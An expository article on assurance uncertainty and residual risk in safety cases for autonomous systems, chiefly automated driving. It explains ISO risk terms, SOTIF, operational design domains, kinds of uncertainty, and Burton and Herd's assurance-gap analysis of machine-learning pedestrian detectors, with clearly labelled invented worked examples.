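# Assurance uncertainty and residual risk in safety cases for open-context autonomous systems

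## Safety cases, open environments and the risk that remains

A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long made such arguments for railways and aircraft. The method is harder to apply to driverless cars, because nobody can describe city traffic completely in advance and the car's software perceives it only through cameras, radar and other sensors that miss things. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call the resulting doubt assurance uncertainty, which they define as a lack of knowledge, and so of confidence, about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, rephrase the same doubt as a residual risk, which engineers can reduce but never eliminate.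 Both descriptions use terms with narrower meanings in engineering than in ordinary speech.

### Risk, hazard and residual risk

The broadest definition of risk in use is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", from ISO 31000, a risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Safety engineers mostly use the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm.

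Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, use the example of a pedestrian to show how a hazard can lead to harm. Wherever cars and pedestrians share a street, a collision is possible, but the hazard is latent. It becomes a hazardous event when the car behaves dangerously near a pedestrian, for instance by failing to brake. Harm follows unless someone or something brings the event under control. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the dangerous behaviour occurs, how long the car spends in places where that behaviour could hurt someone, and how likely someone or something is to avert the collision.

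As an invented example, suppose that 50 pedestrians cross a car's path each day, that its detector misses one in 10,000 of them, and that in nine out of ten misses the pedestrian jumps back or a backup system brakes. If these factors are independent, the car hits someone about once every 2,000 days. Severity is a separate factor, since a collision may bruise someone at 15 km/h and kill them at 50 km/h. Engineers can work on any of these quantities. For example, keeping the car off streets with many pedestrians lowers the exposure without changing the detector's miss rate.

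On this account, safety is freedom from risk above some threshold. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, uses the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", and what counts as unreasonable depends on a society's moral concepts. A car that is safe in this sense can still kill someone. In ordinary usage, "safe" tends to mean not at risk at all, and Nolte and colleagues, in their review of regulation, argue that the difference has practical consequences. A car cautious enough to approach zero risk would hardly provide mobility. Rules that assume absolute safety can therefore leave developers legally exposed for balancing risk against mobility, which they cannot avoid doing, or keep the technology off the road altogether. Most technical standards consider only physical harm, but the review also allows a wider notion that includes violations of things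 people value, such as mobility or legality. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance may do such harm without touching anybody.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after designers have applied their risk-reduction measures. In *Risk Management Core* (2023), a formal vocabulary of risk for automated driving, residual risk must be below the acceptable level before a system counts as safe. Engineers set that level in an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate. According to Guide 51, products carry some risk inherently, so residual risk is not a defect in itself. Its size matters, and the safety case has to supply the grounds for believing the estimate.

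### What a safety case contains

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. Under this definition, assurance requires grounds for confidence and always concerns a particular claim.

A claim, in the standard's sense, is a true-or-false statement that some well-defined property stays within limits. It can also limit the uncertainty about that property and the period and conditions in which the claim holds. For example, a claim might be that, in daylight on the streets of one named district, the detector will miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 within 40 metres during its first two years of service. "The car is safe" is too vague to qualify. Evidence is the data behind the claim, such as results from tests, inspections, simulations and audits. The assurance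 argument is the reasoning for why the evidence and assumptions support the claim.

Suppose the evidence for the detector is its score on 200,000 labelled camera images. That score supports a claim about how the detector will perform on the streets only if the images resemble what the cameras will record in service. If the team collected all the images in summer, the detector may do worse on people in hoods and winter coats. The test results would still be correct, but they would not support the claim.

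ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 defines an argument as valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. An assurance case has to offer a sound argument. But no sample of tests guarantees anything about the untested cases, so an argument from tests is valid only if it includes the premise that the sample represents the conditions of use. A reviewer who checks the logic still cannot tell whether that premise is true, for example when it depends on an assumption about next winter's traffic.

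A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim concerns safety. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) specify that it applies to a given application in a given operating environment. Their template starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It then divides this into two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe if it ends up outside. To support the first, the developers must show that they have sufficiently mitigated all the hazardous scenarios in that context, and argue separately that their list of these scenarios is adequate.

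MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a British-based consortium of manufacturers, suppliers, consultancies and academics, limits the safety claim to the intended usage, reasonably foreseeable misuse, the intended users and the intended environments. It also points out that a vehicle's safety depends partly on the bodies that maintain roads, signs and traffic lights. Each organisation makes assumptions about the work of the others, but no single organisation is responsible for checking them. The safety claim for the whole system may therefore be false even if every organisation substantiates its own claim.

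### Open contexts and operational design domains

Such an argument can establish more when engineers can describe the environment well. A welding robot behind a factory fence is an easy case. Engineers know which parts it handles, how far its arm reaches and how fast it can move, and a switch cuts the power if someone opens the gate. They can list nearly everything that might happen inside the fence and physically prevent much of the rest. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) gives a similar example from transport, the driverless trains of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers restrict access to the tracks and signalling controls how the trains move. Such railways have good safety records.

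A car in city traffic meets children, roadworks, police officers waving drivers through a red light and furniture that has fallen off a van, and this mixture changes from year to year. Engineers call an operating environment that nobody can fully specify when designing the system an open context. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context. Specifying safety requirements for automated driving* (2020), Simon Burton says full specification fails because the environment is too complex and unpredictable, and because it keeps changing after the design is finished.

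Developers respond by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate, including roads, weather, speeds, time of day and other road users. An ODD might admit only the streets of one district, in daylight, without snow, below 50 km/h. This makes the problem much smaller, but the context within those limits remains open and still includes the children and the fallen furniture.

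Burton recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios and widening it as validation builds confidence. He also warns that restrictions add risks. If a car may drive only in certain lighting, it has to measure the light continuously, and that measurement can fail. In a car that shares the driving with a person, more restrictions mean that the person has to take over more often, and each handover is risky. Developers also cannot count on the system staying within its defined context, since a sudden rainstorm can change the conditions around a moving car. The York template therefore has a separate claim for operation outside that context.

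Most of the literature on these questions concerns automated driving, but the problem is more general. McDermid and colleagues also discuss autonomous vessels in heavy seas, drones and robots that pick soft fruit. They note that the same humanoid robot might work in a factory or in a retirement home, with quite different hazards in each. Burton (2022), in *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, adds driverless trains and medical devices. In all these systems, software now makes decisions about details that a human operator used to fill in from a general understanding of the world.

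### Danger with nothing broken

Traditional safety engineering looks for things that break or were built wrongly. ISO 26262, a standard in this tradition, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the cause is a random hardware failure (a chip burns out) or a systematic one (a programmer makes a mistake). It assumes that the intended function is safe and that danger arises only when the system departs from it.

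For a car that has to perceive its surroundings, that assumption fails. A camera can work to specification, and the software can run exactly as written, and the car can still drive into someone. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), with the number ISO 21448, covers this case. Its subject, usually shortened to SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that functional insufficiencies cause. These come in two forms:

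- A specification insufficiency is a gap or error in the description of safe behaviour, or of the conditions the system has to handle. The draft text, ISO (2021), has the example of a system that cannot deal with uncommon road signs because its specification left them out.
- A performance insufficiency is a limit in how well a component does its task. A detector that misses pedestrians at night has one, even if the specification demanded their detection.

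Either weakness can go unnoticed in a vehicle for years. It can cause harm only under a triggering condition, which is a condition in the environment that exposes the weakness and can lead to hazardous behaviour. For the night-time detector, this might be a person in dark clothing crossing between two street lamps. The triggering conditions in ISO 21448 also include reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while the car is only assisting. Another standard covers deliberate attacks that exploit security weaknesses.

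Under the text of ISO 21448, a road sign missing from a specification can be classed as a systematic fault. The standard still justifies separate treatment on the grounds that the remedies differ, which seems right. An engineer can find a software bug by comparing the program with its specification, but that comparison won't reveal a sign the specification omits or a weakness that appears only in a certain light.

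The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. *What are the key considerations for SOTIF-related software development?*, a guide from the engineering firm LHP, describes the sorting as based on whether a scenario is safe or unsafe and whether it is known or unknown.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developers** | The car ahead brakes gently on a dry road. | Low sun blinds the camera at a junction, and testing has revealed the problem. |
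| **Unknown to the developers** | A bus has an unusual paint scheme, and the detector classifies it correctly. | A trailer carries an odd load, and the detector classifies it as open road. |

Development largely aims to empty the right-hand column. Test drives, simulation and analysis turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones. Engineers can then improve the sensor, restrict the function or hand control to a driver, and test whether the remedy works. The two rows require different proof. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that developers have to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios, and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown and unsafe ones. Developers cannot test a remedy for a scenario nobody has identified, so the residual risk from the lower right-hand cell is always an estimate of how often unknown hazardous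 scenarios will occur.

Two later documents extend this pair. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a development and monitoring process for vehicle components that use artificial intelligence. Nolte and colleagues note in their paper on AI that it presupposes existing safety requirements for the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, which MISRA listed in 2024 as guidance still in development, covers the design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system.

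### Chance, missing knowledge and the unconceived

"Unknown" covers several different situations, and writers on uncertainty usually separate three.

Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty due to chance. For example, a pedestrian standing at the kerb may or may not step out in the next second. Engineers can observe thousands of such pedestrians and estimate how often they step out, but a better estimate does not settle what this one will do. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory depends partly on the model in use. A system that tracked the pedestrian's gaze might predict her movements better, and some of the uncertainty previously attributed to chance would turn out to be due to a lack of knowledge.

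Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about something the engineers have already thought to ask. For example, they may know that fog degrades their detector but not how often it misses wheelchair users in fog, because they have never tested that case. More testing helps reduce this kind of uncertainty.

Ontological uncertainty concerns factors that nobody has thought to include in the model. Suppose a team built its model of traffic before shared electric scooters appeared, with categories for pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles. A scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian and moves at the speed of a bicycle. Because the team's list of tests doesn't include scooters, checking for missing entries or unfinished tests would not reveal the gap. An example like this can be given only in hindsight or by an outsider.

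The three kinds do not correspond exactly to the four areas of ISO 21448. An unknown hazardous scenario may be a rare combination of familiar things, such as low sun, a wet road and a reflective van, which a larger test programme would probably find. It may also involve something the model does not represent, which more of the same tests may miss again. Burton and Herd consider this second sort of ignorance unmanageable from within the system's own perspective. Resolving it takes someone with other knowledge of the system and its surroundings, which is one reason the University of York post calls for continuous validation of the system as understanding of its environment grows.

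## How uncertainty about the world and the sensors becomes doubt about safety

Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, attribute doubt about a safety argument to complexity in the street, the car and the driving task. This complexity produces uncertainty, which leads to gaps in the specification and weaknesses in the software, and engineers are then unsure how often the car will fail. The article is theoretical and reports no experiments. It is useful for finding the source of a particular doubt, which matters because different sources need different remedies.

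### Complexity and the semantic gap

Complexity science calls a system complex if it shows emergent behaviour, which arises from the interactions of its parts but which nobody could predict from knowing the parts and their interactions alone. Suppose two driverless cars, each of which has passed all its maker's tests, meet where parked vans leave room for only one. Each waits for the other to pass, and together they block the street. An engineer who thought of this situation would foresee the deadlock, so it may not count as emergent under the strict definition. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) words the definition a little more loosely, as behaviour that engineers would not predict. The looser wording suits safety cases better, because a hazard nobody predicted is missing from the safety case whether or not somebody could have predicted it.

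An analysis of individual components can easily miss harm that arises from interactions between them, even when every component works. Burton and McDermid mention a driver and an automated system that have inconsistent views of the same situation and make conflicting decisions.

Emergence also matters inside the software. A camera delivers a grid of brightness values, and Burton and Herd observe that a pedestrian is an emergent phenomenon at that level, because no single pixel is a piece of a pedestrian on its own. If the software has no category for something in the scene, the pixels alone will not reveal the omission. This is one way complexity leads to ontological uncertainty.

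Complexity also makes it hard to specify what the car should do. The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they specify. Burton and Herd adopt a definition from Bergenhem and colleagues (2015), which attributes the gap to intentions that are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than the written specification. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road. Engineers still have to decide which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the system must detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row it can tolerate before the car does something dangerous.

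Burton and Herd name the complexity and unpredictability of the environment as one of three causes of the semantic gap. A specification that covers people on foot, in wheelchairs and on crutches may still leave out someone lying in the road to reach a ball under a parked car.

Another source of uncertainty is the complexity of the system and its interactions with other machines and people. Designers may specify exactly how the car responds to pedestrians, but once pedestrians learn that the car always stops, they may step out more boldly than the designers assumed.

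The remaining cause is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A human driver understands what a solid white line is for, so nobody needs to specify when the driver may cross it to get round a broken-down lorry. A driverless car lacks that understanding, so somebody has to specify this in advance, and may find that there was never an agreed answer. Burton and Herd therefore treat this cause as a sign that the task itself is ambiguous.

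Burton and McDermid describe the order of causes in two ways. They say that complexity directly causes the semantic gap, which then makes the specification uncertain. In summarizing the same passage, however, they write that uncertainty in the assurance process leads to semantic gaps. Both directions are plausible, because a team with an incomplete specification will write incomplete tests, and a team that does not know what its tests cover is unlikely to notice what its specification lacks.

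### Environment, observations and the technical system

Burton and Herd classify uncertainty by adapting B. E. Lovell's *A Taxonomy of Types of Uncertainty* (1995). Lovell, writing about decision making, distinguished uncertainty that arises in the world, in the evidence and in the decision maker. Burton and Herd rename these sources the environment, the observations and the technical system.

Uncertainty in the environment comes from the disorder and constant change of the physical world and from people's unpredictable actions. Uncertainty in observations comes from measurement. A car's sensors have limited resolution and a limited field of view, and their signals contain noise. Burton and Herd use "observations" instead of Lovell's "evidence" because safety engineers already use "evidence" for the data behind a claim. Lovell's decision maker was also limited by failing memory, lack of time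 and mistaken mental models. The equivalent sources of uncertainty in a car are the algorithms, rules of thumb and learned models it uses to interpret sensor data and choose an action.

A child is standing behind a parked van at dusk. She may or may not run into the road, which is uncertainty in the environment. The camera picks up only her feet below the van, as a few dark pixels, so the observation is poor. The detector, trained mostly on whole figures, classifies the feet as part of the van, which is a weakness of the technical system. A better detector might recognise the feet, but it would not show whether she is about to run, so the car would still have to slow down.

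These sources lead to the two kinds of insufficiency in ISO 21448. Since nobody can describe the environment completely, the specification omits some conditions and does not define the right behaviour in others. Sometimes this is because people disagree about what the right behaviour is. For example, passengers want to reach their destination, while pedestrians want vehicles to keep their distance. Burton and Herd count such competing objectives, and differing views of acceptable risk, among the causes of specification insufficiencies.

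Poor observations directly cause performance insufficiencies, for example when a camera cannot distinguish a dark coat from a dark street. They also affect the specification, because designers learn about traffic largely from recordings made with similar sensors. Uncertainty in the technical system makes its performance unpredictable. The software may respond differently to two nearly identical inputs, or arbitrarily to an unfamiliar one.

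Assurance uncertainty arises when people try to judge how much of this uncertainty remains. Burton and Herd interpret it as a form of observation uncertainty in which engineers observe the car. Engineers have to infer how safe the car is from test results, much as the car has to infer the state of its surroundings from camera images, and in both cases the sample is limited and may be distorted. The resulting doubt may concern the validity of the evidence, the reasoning from it, the choice of the overall claim, or whether the argument will still hold over time.

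Assurance uncertainty is therefore distinct from poor performance. Developers may have too few tests to show that an excellent detector is excellent, or many good results for a mediocre one, all from easy conditions.

### The same chain in a machine-learning component

Supervised machine learning puts part of the specification into the data. To build a pedestrian detector, programmers collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and adjust the internal weights of a neural network until its outputs match the marks, rather than writing rules for recognising a pedestrian. For machine-learning components like this, Burton and Herd restate the three sources of uncertainty as the input space and task, the data, and the model.

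The input space is the set of all inputs the component could receive. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Nearly all are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the ones that show a street or record whether each contains a pedestrian. Developers therefore describe the input space in words and categories, which may leave things out. These possible omissions correspond to uncertainty in the environment.

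The chosen datasets take the place of the missing list, and Burton and Herd call them an implicit specification. A gap in the images therefore has the same effect as a gap in a requirements document. The images may come from the wrong city or cover too few kinds of weather. The labels may also be wrong, and wrong labels in the test data can hide failures. If the people labeling the images tend to overlook pedestrians half hidden behind cars, and the detector misses the same pedestrians, the test scores each miss as correct.

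Computer-generated images avoid most labelling mistakes because the program that draws each pedestrian can also record its position. But the artificial streets may differ from real ones in ways that affect the detector's performance and that nobody has noticed.

Burton's 2023 talk *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a "specification paradox". Developers turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the behaviour they want, but they must then specify the conditions under which the learned behaviour is safe. If they test with data from the same collection they trained on, the test shares any blind spots in that collection.

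The model adds uncertainty of its own. Burton and Herd argue that a model performs best when its complexity matches the task's. A large network trained on a simple task may fit accidental details of its examples, and a small network trained on a hard task may miss differences that matter. Either can fail on images it has not seen.

The theory of probably approximately correct learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, gives conditions under which a learned rule will, with high probability, have a low error rate. The training examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the later inputs, and there must be enough of them, with more needed for more complex models. Burton and Herd note that these conditions often fail in practice. For example, thirty video frames of one pedestrian crossing the road are not independent. One consequence is that a network's confidence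 scores may not match its accuracy. In his paper on the causal model, Burton says that ideally about 80% of the detections to which a network assigns a confidence of 0.8 would be correct.

The three layers depend on one another. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) imagine a network that classifies pedestrians with 99% accuracy on benchmark data, in a car with safeguards against the remaining 1% of errors. The accuracy figure may still be too weak a basis for a safety argument, because its meaning depends on the quality of the test data, which depends on how well the developers understand the streets and the task. A mistake in that understanding affects both the test data and the safety argument, even though the measured accuracy stays at 99%.

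The step from such a weakness to a dangerous act has a structure of its own, which Burton adapts from dependability engineering, where a fault leads to an error and an error to a failure. For a detector that has trouble at night, the steps might be these:

1. The training set contains few people in dark clothing, which is the cause.
2. The trained network recognises such people unreliably, which is the insufficiency.
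3. Somebody in a dark coat crosses between two street lamps, which is the triggering condition.
4. The network reports an empty road, which is the error.
5. Later processing does not correct the error and the car keeps its speed, which is the failure.

Engineers can intervene at several of these steps, for example by adding people in dark clothing to the training set, keeping the car off unlit streets, or comparing the camera's output with radar. False alarms can be easier to catch than misses, because software can discard a supposed pedestrian who appears in one frame and is gone in the next, while a missed pedestrian may leave nothing to check. Burton therefore suggests that developers may do better to accept some scattered false alarms in return for fewer misses, and he is wary of benchmark scores that combine the two kinds of error.

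### The safety contract

Burton and Herd express the aim of safety assurance as a contract, which they take from earlier work by Burton and others. Whenever an input meets the stated assumptions, the output must meet the stated guarantees:

$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

The sign ∀ means "for all" and ⇒ means "implies". The letters stand for the following:

- *I* is the input space, and *i* is a single input, such as one camera image.
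- *A(i)* is true if the input meets the assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the system, for instance that it is daytime and the lens is clean.
- *M* is the model, and *M(i)* is its output for that input, such as a set of boxes drawn around pedestrians.
- *G(i, M(i))* is true if this output meets the guarantees for this input. One example in the article is locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres.

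An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so the contract holds for every input outside the assumptions, whatever the model does. If the developers assumed daylight, a detector that misses everyone at night does not break the contract. The safety case therefore also needs an argument that the assumptions are valid and continue to hold during operation. Burton states this requirement but leaves it aside in his paper.

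No realistic perception component will satisfy the contract for every input. Burton and Herd replace the demand for perfection with a demand for a sufficient probability of success:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M(i))} p_{\mathrm{ODD}}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} p_{\mathrm{ODD}}(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

Here *p*_ODD(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* in the operational design domain, and these probabilities add up to one over the whole input space. The sign ∧ means "and". The upper sum is the probability that an input meets the assumptions and receives an acceptable output. The lower sum is the probability that an input meets the assumptions. Their ratio is the probability that the model fulfils its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold. Common inputs count for more than rare ones, so a weakness in ordinary rain lowers this ratio more than an equal weakness in hail.

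Burton defines *AC*, the acceptance criterion, as the minimum tolerable probability that the model fulfils its guarantees, so an *AC* of 0.99 allows a failure rate of at most 1%. The formula does not set the value of *AC*, and according to Burton and McDermid, ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a quantitative criterion for how many unknown triggering conditions may remain.

Written this way, safety is a decision under risk in the sense of Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight distinguished risk, where the decision maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where she knows only the outcomes. Burton and Herd see the role of safety assurance as making decisions under risk possible where certainty is out of reach. The formula assumes this has already been done. Its definition of acceptable safety is precise but depends on the distribution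 *p*_ODD, which nobody can characterise perfectly for city traffic.

### The assurance gap

Developers have to work with what they can measure. They take a finite set of samples, each written *j*, and count. Burton and Herd define the estimated failure rate of the model as

$$\lambda_M = \frac{\#\{j \in I : A(j) \wedge \neg G(j, M(j))\}}{\#\{j \in I : A(j)\}}$$

where # means "the number of" and ¬ means "not". This is the number of samples that meet the assumptions but fail the guarantees, divided by the number that meet the assumptions. If 1 − *λ*_M is at least *AC*, developers might infer that the model is acceptably safe. The calculation gives every sample the same weight, as if all inputs were equally likely in operation, and Burton and Herd caution that this may not be so.

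Often developers cannot observe the guarantees directly either. Whether a detector's errors would lead to a collision depends on the car's speed, the brakes and what the pedestrian does. Developers therefore measure properties of the model, such as its accuracy or its robustness to small changes in the image, and suppose that these are related to the guarantees. With *P(j, M(j))* for "the output on sample *j* has the required properties", the whole approach rests on an approximation:

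$$\frac{\#\{j \in I : A(j) \wedge P(j, M(j))\}}{\#\{j \in I : A(j)\}} \;\approx\; \frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M(i))} p_{\mathrm{ODD}}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} p_{\mathrm{ODD}}(i)}$$

The left side comes from the test and the right side from operation. Burton and Herd call both sides failure rates, as do Herd and Burton a year later, although the formulas count successes. The mistake is harmless if the failure rate is one minus the success rate, because the difference between the two sides then changes only in sign.

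The assurance gap is the difference between the failure rate estimated in testing and the rate in operation. It is a problem mainly because its size is unknown. If engineers knew that their test understated the failure rate by 1.5 percentage points, they would add 1.5 points to the estimate. In his talk, Burton reduces the problem to asking which samples are representative of the input domain and which combination of properties best represents the guarantees.

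### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a team tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, 9,000 of daytime scenes and 1,000 of night scenes. Each image shows one pedestrian. The detector misses 9 pedestrians by day and 50 by night. For now, a miss counts as a failure.

| | Images | Misses | Miss rate | Share of test | Share of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
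| **Night** | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 10% | 40% |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 59 | 0.59% | 100% | 100% |

The estimated failure rate is 59 in 10,000, or 0.59%. In operation, however, 40% of the inputs come from night driving, where the detector fails on 5% of inputs, compared with 0.1% for the rest. The failure rate in operation is therefore 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%, about three and a half times the estimate. If the acceptance criterion requires 99% success, the detector meets it in testing, with 99.41%, but not in operation, where its success rate is 97.94%.

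The difference is 1.47 percentage points and arises because the test set contains too few night scenes. The model also contributes, because the difference equals the error in the share of night images (30 points) multiplied by the gap between the day and night miss rates (4.9 points). If the detector were equally good by day and by night, the wrong mix would not cause this difference. The weakness at night is visible in the results when the 50 night misses are separated from the daytime ones.

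A team that knows the true share of night driving can correct the estimate by reweighting, without collecting new images. But the 40% share is a claim about the environment and may stop being true. If the operator later runs more cars in the evening and the share rises to 60%, the failure rate rises to 3.04%, even though the detector and test results haven't changed. Burton and Herd list this loss of validity over time among the specification insufficiencies of an open context.

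Suppose that a new kind of reflective rain cape, which nobody foresaw, comes into fashion. If it appears in one input in 1,000 and the detector misses its wearers half the time, it adds about 0.05 points and brings the total to roughly 2.11%. The uncertainty here comes from the description of the input space, which omits the cape. Reweighting the test set cannot help, because it contains no capes. The addition is small only because the example assumes these figures. A team that has never thought of the cape cannot estimate how common it is or how often the detector misses its wearers. The small change in the average also obscures the much higher risk to the wearers themselves.

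Chance also contributes to the gap. Another 1,000 night images might easily have produced 40 misses or 60, and the corrected estimate would then have been 1.66% or 2.46%. This is uncertainty from the observations, which statistical methods can bound more directly than any other part of the gap, provided the night images are a random sample of the nights on which the car will drive.

The rest of the gap lies between the properties and the guarantees. A camera takes many images a second, so a miss in one image rarely causes a collision, and the acceptance criterion in Burton's own pedestrian example concerns correct detection within a sequence of images. Suppose, in the invented case, that the car is in danger only if the detector misses the same person in five images in a row. If the misses at night are independent, this happens to about three pedestrians in ten million (0.05⁵). If instead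 the detector always misses the same 5% of people, because of their dark coats, it happens to one pedestrian in twenty. The miss rate per image is 5% in both cases, but the results differ by a factor of 160,000.

The assurance gap can thus make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If misses are independent, the miss rate per image greatly overstates the danger. Burton therefore recommends that developers measure how errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

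### Narrowing the gap

Developers rarely rely on a single measured rate. Burton describes an argument from several properties, each with its own test set, measure and target value, such as a minimum robustness or a minimum coverage of known conditions. If the model meets all the targets, the developers infer that the system meets its acceptance criterion. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" that should be made as small as possible. His formula writes it as an inductive implication, because the conclusion does not follow by logic alone. The argument also needs evidence that the measured properties are connected with dangerous failures, and Burton criticises much machine learning research for improving one property at a time without showing this connection.

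Safeguards during operation can lower the failure rate itself. In the day-and-night example, a radar check that catches four in five of the night-time misses would reduce the rate from 2.06% to 0.46%, well within the criterion. The proportion of errors that a safeguard catches is its diagnostic coverage. This is also estimated from samples, so there is a gap between the estimate and the true value. If the radar also does badly with people standing close to parked cars, and the test included few such cases, the true coverage will be lower than four in five.

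A simpler option is to change the assumptions by restricting the detector to daylight. The failure rate is then 0.1% both in the test and on the road, apart from the capes, and the team no longer needs to know how much driving happens at night. The car does have to measure the light reliably, and any such limit brings a similar requirement, but Burton and Herd still consider restrictions on the task, the system and the environment essential.

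Burton and Herd also conclude that a carefully built and continually revised safety argument may eventually be good enough where the environment and the task are highly uncertain but engineers understand the system's behaviour well. Such an argument may also succeed for an opaque network that performs a simple, well-defined task. Where the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they hold that a convincing argument for an acceptably low residual risk "is not conceivable" with the methods available in 2023.

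A safety argument for a simple chassis-control function, published by Burton and colleagues in 2021, gives some support for the easier end of this range. Burton and Herd call it convincing because the developers could establish the relevant properties of both the environment and the model with high certainty. However, this is a single case, and Burton is an author of both the argument and the assessment. For the middle of the range, Burton and McDermid say that recognising traffic signs to warn a driver about the speed limit leaves less uncertainty than recognising pedestrians for automated driving in a city.

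No measurement supports the judgement about whether a convincing safety argument is possible in the hardest cases. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* treats the complexity of the task, the data and the model as continuous, which makes it harder to say at what level a convincing argument becomes impossible. Burton and Herd leave a better measure of task complexity to future research. Burton and McDermid expect any such measure to be relative, comparing a system with kinds of system that engineers already understand.

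## Where doubt enters a safety argument

An assessor who finds a safety argument unconvincing has to identify the weak part so that the developers know what to repair. Burton and Herd look for weak parts using a method from Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues' *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), which requires a separate argument to justify confidence in the safety argument. They then classify the doubt at each point by kind and severity.

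### The safety argument and the confidence argument

Safety cases often mix explanations of how the design controls a hazard, such as how a backup brake prevents collisions, with reasons to trust the case, such as the testers' training. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this mixture produces long, rambling documents in which reviewers overlook weaknesses and writers include material without thinking through its relevance.

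Their solution is to write two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, with the evidence for them. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. The two connect at assurance claim points, which are marked places where the safety argument relies on an assertion that a sceptic could question. There are three kinds of assertion:

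- An asserted context is the assumption that background information, such as a list of hazards, is right for this system and its use.
- An asserted solution is the assumption that a piece of evidence is good enough to support a claim. ("Solution" is the term for evidence in the diagrams that safety engineers draw of their arguments.)
- An asserted inference is the assumption that several smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish a larger one.

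Hawkins and colleagues use an insulin pump as an example. The claim that the pump is safe for routine use rests on smaller claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reactions. The pump could control all five hazards and still be unsafe if the list omits a sixth, so the list needs its own confidence argument. The design document needs one too, because the word processor might have corrupted it, for example. That argument can use the lack of reports of such corruption as evidence that an error is unlikely. It can also include the fact that tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document, so the safety argument does not depend heavily on the document being right.

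An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a safety argument. These gaps show an assessor where to look for counter-evidence. Suppose a safety argument claims that a program always returns a value, but nobody has analysed whether the program can loop forever. The analysis might support or refute the claim. Developers can respond to such a gap by doing the analysis, adding independent evidence, changing the design or restricting how people use the system. They cannot close every gap, so Hawkins and colleagues advise spending effort in proportion to the risk each one carries.

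A confidence argument also rests on evidence that someone might doubt, so justifying that evidence could in principle go on forever. Hawkins and colleagues stop once no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence supports the claim. This works for the insulin pump because safety engineers widely accept the strategy of arguing hazard by hazard. But in 2023 Burton and Herd saw no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a safety-critical machine learning function, so reasonable observers may disagree long before the argument reaches that stopping point.

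### Grading the doubt

Burton and Herd take one scale from the economist Sheila Dow (2012), who distinguishes levels of uncertainty by what a person is uncertain about. They use its first four levels. The examples in this table come from the hypothetical detector that missed 50 pedestrians in 1,000 night images.

| Level | Subject of the uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Chance variation in the world | Will a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians miss the next one? |
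| **2** | The degree of belief that the evidence supports | Is the true miss rate really 5%? |
| **3** | The completeness of the evidence | Do images from dry nights tell the team anything about rain? |
| **4** | Knowledge of the structure that produces the outcomes | Does darkness cause the misses, or something the team has never recorded? |

If the images are a random sample of the nights in question, statistics can handle the first two levels. The 50 observed misses are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 3.7% to 6.5%, at the 95% confidence level. With 500 misses in 10,000 images, this range would narrow to about 4.6% to 5.4%.

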